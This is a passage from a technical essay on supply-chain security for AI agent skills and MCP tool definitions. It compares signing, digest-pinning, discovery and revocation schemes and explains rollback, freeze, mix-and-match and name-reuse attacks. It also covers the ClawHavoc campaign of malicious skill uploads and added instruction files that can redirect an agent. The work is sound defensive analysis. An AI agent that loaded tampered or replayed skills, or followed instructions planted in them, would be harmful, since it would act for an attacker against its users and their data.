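The argument for adding signed version information to the protocol is that only the publisher knows which version of a tool definition is newest. A gateway can compare digests to detect that two definitions differ, but it can't determine from the digests which came first or whether a third exists. Version numbers and dates signed by the publisher would supply that information and also protect definitions that pass through a proxy.

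Signatures can be hard to add without changing the protocol. Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1* puts the signature in an extra field of the tool definition, but jkelly-dev1 found that the official Python software discards top-level fields it doesn't recognize, so an ordinary client built with it would lose the signature. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) instead proposes a signed wrapper around ordinary MCP messages, with protection against replayed messages, which both the client and the server would have to support. Even then, a server could put an old definition in a new message, so the client would still need to compare versions.

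The two approaches defend against different attackers, and a company with important tools needs both. Until the protocol offers signed versions, the company can use the method described earlier for outside tools, publishing a tested copy of each manifest in its own TUF repository. The client would then compare that copy with the payment server's live response and refuse to load the tool if the server sent manifest 6 or an unreviewed definition.

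With this comparison in place, even an honest update will block the payment tool until the agent's company reviews the change, so the two companies would benefit from agreeing on advance notice and a period when the server supports both versions.

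## Skill files: registries, loaders and signatures

A skill is a folder that the client downloads in full, unlike a tool on a remote server. Its publisher can sign it, a user can pin it, and a registry could publish signed lists of current versions, as repositories using The Update Framework (TUF) do. In mid-2026, few skill registries did any of this. Installing a skill usually fetched whatever its source repository contained at that moment.

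### From the repository to the registry

A skill registry may store the files itself, or it may be a searchable index or a plain list of GitHub repositories. Suppose a registry links to a public repository that contains refund-helper, the skill from the first section. In most skill formats, "version" means the contents of the repository's default branch when the loader fetches them, so the author can change the skill for everyone who installs it afterwards with a single push and no release. A tag such as "v1" is only slightly more reliable, because the author can move it to another commit. A few loaders let the user request a particular commit, and fewer still record which commit they installed.

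A loader that works this way checks for none of the three attacks. It has no earlier version number to reveal a rollback, no expiry date to reveal a freeze, and no list of skills released together to reveal a mix-and-match attack.

Git keeps some of the missing information, because each commit contains the identifier of the commit before it. A loader that stored the last commit it installed could use these identifiers to work out whether the branch had since moved forward or back. This would detect a return to an old commit, but not old text that someone with write access had committed again as a new change. A loader that downloads only the current files can't make the comparison.

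A skill's name can also pass to a new owner, because some registries free a deleted skill's name after a fixed period, such as 90 days. If the author deletes refund-helper, a stranger can register the name on day 91 and publish a different skill as version 1.0. Registries usually refuse to overwrite an existing version, but if the check uses an internal identifier instead of the public name, the stranger's upload counts as a new skill. A client that has recorded only "refund-helper 1.0" will then download the stranger's files.

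This exploits the same lack of a reliable record as a rollback, though it isn't one because the files are new. Registries could address it by applying TUF's rule that no entry may disappear from the snapshot, which would keep deleted names permanently reserved. Package registries started doing this after attackers had reused names.

### Several sources for one name

Many users get skills from more than one source, such as their company's marketplace, a community registry and the project they are working on. If two sources offer a skill with the same name and the loader takes the highest version number, anyone who can publish to one source can replace a skill from the other by using a higher number. If the loader takes the first match instead, and that source is out of date, the user gets an accidental rollback.

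Loaders often search a general package registry such as npm or PyPI when the skill registry has no match, and some also do this when the skill registry has the skill but not the requested version. It is safer to tie each skill to one source and report an error if that source can't supply it, because version numbers from different publishers have no common order.

An Internet-Draft on the website of the IETF (2026), the internet's main standards body, would tie skills to their publishers' web addresses. An agent would reject any skill whose address didn't begin with the publisher's declared prefix. On a shared site such as GitHub, the prefix would have to cover only one organization's pages, since otherwise the agent would trust everyone on the site. But the draft's GitHub example points to a file on the "main" branch, whose contents can change at any time, so the address identifies the publisher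 but not the version.

### Lock files without digests

After installing a skill, a loader may write a lock file so that it can reinstall the same skill later. This file typically records a name and a version but no digest. The registry has often computed a digest for every file at publication, but the client's lock file format has no field for them. Go, npm and Rust's Cargo record digests in their equivalent files, so a moved tag or a reused name doesn't silently change a locked project.

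The small loader skr gives skills the same protection. When a user installs a skill by tag, the loader records the SHA-256 digest that the tag points to. Later installations use the digest, so a moved tag has no effect until the user runs the update command. The update is the weak point, because the new digest doesn't show whether the tag has moved to a newer release or an older one.

### Updates and withdrawals

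Many loaders update skills automatically the next time the agent starts. They reinstall each entry in the lock file, usually without asking the user about new permissions. If refund-helper 1.0 needs no passwords and version 1.0.1 asks for the company's cloud credentials, the update goes ahead because the user's approval applies to the skill's name. The approval also still applies if the skill's owner or source repository changes, since updates follow renames, mergers and transfers.

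The same arrangement makes a rollback worse, because an older release may request permissions that the author later removed, and the client would grant them again without a prompt. A loader should compare the incoming skill's permissions with those the user last approved, whether the version number has gone up or down.

Several package managers now impose a waiting period before new releases reach clients, but this was still uncommon for skills in mid-2026. OpenClaw's SkillsWatcher feature instead reloads a skill as soon as its files change, even during a session. An agent may then follow instructions from the old SKILL.md while opening reference files from the new release.

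Some skill authors have built their own version checks. One of them, who writes joost.blog and publishes skills based on technical guides, calls a skill without such a check "cached documentation". The original method put a version number in each SKILL.md and a list of current versions in the repository. Each skill included an instruction for the agent to check the list on every use and offer any available update. This worked, but it used tokens even when nothing had changed, and it could interrupt a task to reload the skill.

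The check is a useful reminder for honest users but weak protection against an attacker. The list is unsigned, so someone who can replay an old skill can also replay an old list. The instruction to check is part of the skill, so versions from before the author added it don't trigger the check.

Withdrawals reach users even less reliably. If a registry is a list of repositories, removing a bad skill means deleting its entry, which doesn't help people who have already downloaded it. Some registries can't withdraw a single version without also hiding everything else by the same publisher. Vulnerability scanners can't easily find the bad skills that remain installed, because skills have no standard identifier for matching them to published warnings.

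### NVIDIA's signed skills

NVIDIA puts the OMS signature for each skill in a separate file, `skill.oms.sig`, at the top level of the skill's folder. To verify a skill, a user needs the folder, the signature file and NVIDIA's root certificate, which identifies the company as the signer.

Users can skip the strict check for added files, but NVIDIA advises against doing so in production without a documented reason. The check matters for skills because an agent may open any file in the folder, so an added page of instructions could change what the agent does even if every signed file is intact. NVIDIA also tells users to verify the final installed folder and to verify it again after any local change. A digest of a downloaded archive can't protect the folder after the loader has unpacked it.

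NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes a process that ends with signing the skill. Before that, the skill goes through a security scan, a comparison with skills already in the catalog, and a trial in which agents attempt tasks with and without it. A skill that doesn't improve the agents' work isn't ready for release, even if it passed the scan. The publisher also completes a skill card covering the skill's purpose, owner and known risks.

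No step in this procedure checks whether the folder is the latest version. The procedure sets no expiry date or maximum age for skills, and it doesn't specify how users learn that a new release has replaced theirs. The root certificate presumably expires, as certificates normally do, but until then every release signed under it would pass, however old.

An attacker who controls a mirror can therefore roll a client back to a faulty release or freeze it there, and strict verification will still succeed. If the folder includes its skill card and benchmark report, those will be genuine too, so a careful reviewer could complete NVIDIA's checklist for users without finding anything wrong.

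As with model files, the signature prevents mixing file versions within a folder. It doesn't cover combinations of skills, so a client could install one skill from this month and another from last year.

NVIDIA already has much of what it needs to close these gaps. Its release checklist requires the version or signing identifier on the skill card to match the release. If the card is in the signed folder and includes a version number, a loader could store that number and refuse any lower one. NVIDIA also updates its catalog from its product teams every day. If it signed a dated list of current releases with each update, clients could detect a freeze within about a day.

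Users who follow NVIDIA's instructions download the root certificate from the main branch of its public skills repository on GitHub. Anyone who took over that repository could replace the certificate and the skills together. Users should get the certificate once, confirm it through another channel and keep that copy.

### What a loader does with a signature

A signature helps only if the loader restricts which signers it accepts. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a loader with a fixed list of trusted signers, each with a limit on how sensitive a skill they may sign. The loader runs its checks when the agent starts, before the agent reads any outside input. It refuses a skill if the manifest contains unknown fields, the signer isn't on the list, the signature doesn't match, or the skill exceeds the signer's limit.

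The loader then locks the list, so a malicious message that reaches the agent later can't add a signer. The lock also prevents removals, so if someone steals a signer's key while the agent is running, the operator would presumably have to restart the agent to make it stop trusting that key. This is a reason to restart long-running agents regularly.

These checks would accept a skill from two years ago if the same person had signed it. Such a loader is a natural place to add rollback protection, because it already reads a signed manifest before loading anything. It would also have to keep a record, across restarts, of the highest version it had accepted for each skill.

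### The Agent Skills Discovery draft

Cloudflare's *Agent Skills Discovery via Well-Known URIs* (2026) proposes a way to find skills without a central registry. A company puts an index at a fixed location on its website, where an agent that knows the domain can find it. Each entry gives a skill's name, type, description, address and SHA-256 digest. The type is either a single SKILL.md or an archive of the whole folder.

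Version 0.2.0, dated March 12, 2026, added the digest requirement. The Website Specification's *Agent Skills discovery* listed that version as the current draft in May. A client must compute the digest of each file it downloads and refuse any file whose digest doesn't match the one in the index. This is useful when a company keeps its index on its own server and its skills with an outside hosting service, because the service can't change a skill without causing a mismatch. Clients also must not run a skill's scripts by default.

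The index has no signature, no expiry date and no version number for the skills. Its one version field, `$schema`, identifies the format of the index. Whoever controls the website can therefore write a new index to match any files, and the client's only assurance about the publisher is its secure connection to the domain. Cloudflare recommends that clients keep a list of trusted domains, which limits who can supply skills but doesn't help if an attacker takes over a trusted domain.

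A rollback would look like an ordinary update, because comparing digests shows that a skill has changed but not which version is newer. In the refund-helper example, the digest of version 1 begins 4c1e and that of version 2 begins 9b07. A client that has version 2 fetches the index and finds 4c1e. Following the draft's instructions to compare digests to detect changes, the client downloads version 1, checks that its digest matches the index, and installs it.

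An attacker could freeze the client at version 1 by replaying the index that lists it. Because the digest in that index matches the client's stored copy, the client skips the download. The draft also tells clients to follow the server's caching instructions and suggests keeping skills for a full session, which makes an old index harder to notice. As with MCP tool lists, the server sets how long its own response counts as fresh.

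The index gives some protection against accidental mixtures because it covers all of a publisher's skills. A client that downloaded everything in the index immediately would have a matching set. But the draft has clients fetch each skill when a task calls for it, perhaps hours after fetching the index. If the publisher has replaced the file in the meantime, the new file won't match the digest in the index, and the client has to fetch the index again. It may then hold one skill from the old index and one from the new.

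Publishers can avoid the mismatch by giving every release its own address, which the draft allows. Old files then stay available for clients still using the old index, as in TUF's consistent snapshots. An attacker who can rewrite the index can still combine releases from any dates.

The index would need a rising version number and an expiry date, as well as a signature, to stop rollbacks and freezes. Clients must ignore fields they don't recognize, so publishers could add these fields now without breaking existing clients, but those clients would get no protection from them.

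AgentSkills CLI's *Well-known endpoints* describes a loader that looks for an index at the current location, then at the location used by version 0.1.0 of the format, which had no digests. If a publisher moves to the new format but leaves the old index in place, a client that can't find the new index may install whatever the old one lists. Publishers should delete the old index, and a loader that has received an index with digests from a site should refuse any later index from that site without them.

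The Website Specification calls adoption early and the draft a "low-cost bet, not a settled standard", but documentation companies have started to use it. Ryaboy, a content strategist at Mintlify, reports that a single command installs skills from any documentation site the company hosts. A format this easy to publish could spread quickly, so it would be better to add versions and dates before many loaders depend on it.

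### OWASP's advice on updates

OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (version 0.5, June 2026) lists the main security risks of agent skills. It describes "update drift" as two opposite problems. Some users never install a fix for a known fault, while others automatically install a malicious update. OWASP recommends pinning each skill to a digest, checking the signature on every update and, in companies, having a person approve updates. It also recommends keeping an inventory of each skill's version, digest and date of last verification.

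For production systems, OWASP proposes a "freeze" mode that blocks changes to skills while the agent is running. This differs from a freeze attack because the operator chooses it and can still check for new releases.

The update-drift entry describes a rollback attack in which an attacker manipulates the loader's choice of version so that it installs a vulnerable one. But OWASP's remedies don't include refusing lower version numbers. A digest pin blocks the attack only until someone changes the pin, and a signature check would let the old version through.

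Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* reports that OWASP published version 1.0 of the list on August 17, 2026. Digest pins and a ban on reloading skills outside development prevent unwanted updates but not missed fixes, although Adversa, a security company whose researchers reviewed that version, says they close the update-drift risk. To catch missed fixes, OWASP suggests an automatic alert when a published vulnerability matches an installed skill, but this will be hard to build until skills have standard identifiers.

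### Logs and revocation

The June 2026 text of OWASP's *AST02 — Supply Chain Compromise* recommends that publishers sign a digest covering SKILL.md and every other file the skill declares. It also recommends pinning the packages a skill's scripts use and recording every publication, update and deletion in a public log.

Such a log could help detect rollbacks, because a client that read a skill's whole history would find any later update or deletion. OWASP's sample code fetches a skill's log but accepts the skill if its digest appears anywhere in it, so version 1 of refund-helper would pass even after the log had recorded version 2. The client should require the digest to belong to the latest release, or to an older release that the publisher still supports. It also needs proof that the log is recent.

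OWASP's advice on revocation comes closest to addressing freeze attacks. A registry should be able to revoke one version by its digest, everything signed with a stolen key, or all of a publisher's skills. The program running the agent should check for revocations whenever it loads a skill, and may reuse an earlier result only for a limited time.

Like the list of withdrawn skills, this works under attack only if the answers are signed and dated, and if the program stops loading skills when it can't get a fresh answer. OWASP's entry doesn't specify either condition.

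Revocation doesn't replace version checks either, because publishers don't normally revoke a release just because a newer one exists. If they did, clients would reject every old release, including those that users had pinned for a good reason, such as the new version not working with their other skills.

A skill in OWASP's proposed manifest format, *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, must have a version number and a digest, and should be signed if it is meant for production. The format has no field for an expiry date or the address of a revocation service. A manifest can specify the oldest agent software the skill works with, but not which other skills it belongs with.

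Even one company's copies of a skill can end up with different versions. Contentstack's *Release and Versioning* says that its skills are bundled for several coding tools and that three separate files record the package version. If a developer updates only some of these files, the version can "drift silently between tools". Contentstack tells its developers to keep the files in sync and to check the list of skills against the folder. A program could run both checks before each release, and a signature over the whole bundle would then let users check that they had received the matching set.

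### Public incidents

The documented attacks on skill users have used malicious uploads. In the ClawHavoc campaign of January 2026, attackers used 12 accounts to publish 1,184 malicious skills on ClawHub, according to OWASP. At the peak, five of ClawHub's seven most downloaded skills were malware. The attackers needed only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old to publish a skill.

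Li and colleagues describe how automated accounts downloaded malicious skills in large numbers and gave them good reviews, which moved one to the top of its category. Neither users nor agents verified publishers' identities before choosing a skill. Signatures would have helped if users had accepted skills only from publishers they had reason to trust.

None of the skill incidents that OWASP, Li and colleagues or Adversa AI describe was a rollback, freeze or mix-and-match attack. Adversa AI also catalogued nine public incidents involving AI coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026, and none involved a malicious skill. Most of the damage came from legitimate tools with too much authority.

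OWASP's evidence for update drift includes an attack made possible by old software. After researchers disclosed serious flaws in OpenClaw, 12,812 installations were still open to attack at one count. But the flaws were in the agent program, not in a skill. The installations were out of date because their owners hadn't updated them, and nobody has shown that an attacker was hiding the fix.

The absence of known cases is weak evidence that these attacks don't happen, because a lock file without digests doesn't show whether an old version of a skill has been restored under the same name, and few operators would think to check. It is stronger evidence that attackers haven't needed them. While anyone can publish a harmful skill, attackers have little reason to search for an old signed release with an exploitable flaw.

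That may change as signatures spread. Bhardwaj models an attacker who can alter a registry's entries and put back any skill they have seen, but can't forge signatures. If clients accepted only signed skills, replaying an old one would be among the few attacks left. Linux package managers were in this position in 2008, when signatures had made packages hard to forge and replaying old ones was easier.

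### Six checks compared

The table compares the schemes with two loaders and with TUF. "No" means the published design lacks the check, and "unknown" means the documentation doesn't make clear whether the check exists.

| Scheme or loader | Content | Publisher | Version order | Expiry | Consistency of the set | Revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's signed skills | Yes, the whole folder | Yes | No | No | Within one folder | Unknown |
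| Discovery draft 0.2.0 | Yes, against the index | By web domain only | No | No | One publisher's index, unsigned | Only by changing the index |
| OWASP's advice | Yes | Yes | Through pins only | For revocation answers only | Pinned packages only | Yes, at loading |
| skr | Yes, from the lock file | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Same set as in the lock file | Unknown |
| OpenClaw with ClawHub | Unknown | No signatures in January 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
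| TUF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Within one repository | Yes, by removing files or keys |

A company can set up an internal mirror of approved skills without waiting for the registries. OWASP recommends this and cites similar advice from the security company Trail of Bits. If the mirror is a TUF repository, the company's agents get all six checks for the skills on it. When staff import a skill, they can verify NVIDIA's signature, review the folder and add it to the next snapshot. The agents' loaders should then accept skills only from the mirror and leave automatic updates to the TUF client.

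An attacker can still target the import step by freezing the company's view of a public registry. The staff then won't learn that a skill has a fix, and the mirror will keep distributing the old version with fresh timestamps. Checking the publisher's repository from a second network makes this attack harder, as does asking the publishers of important skills to announce their releases directly.
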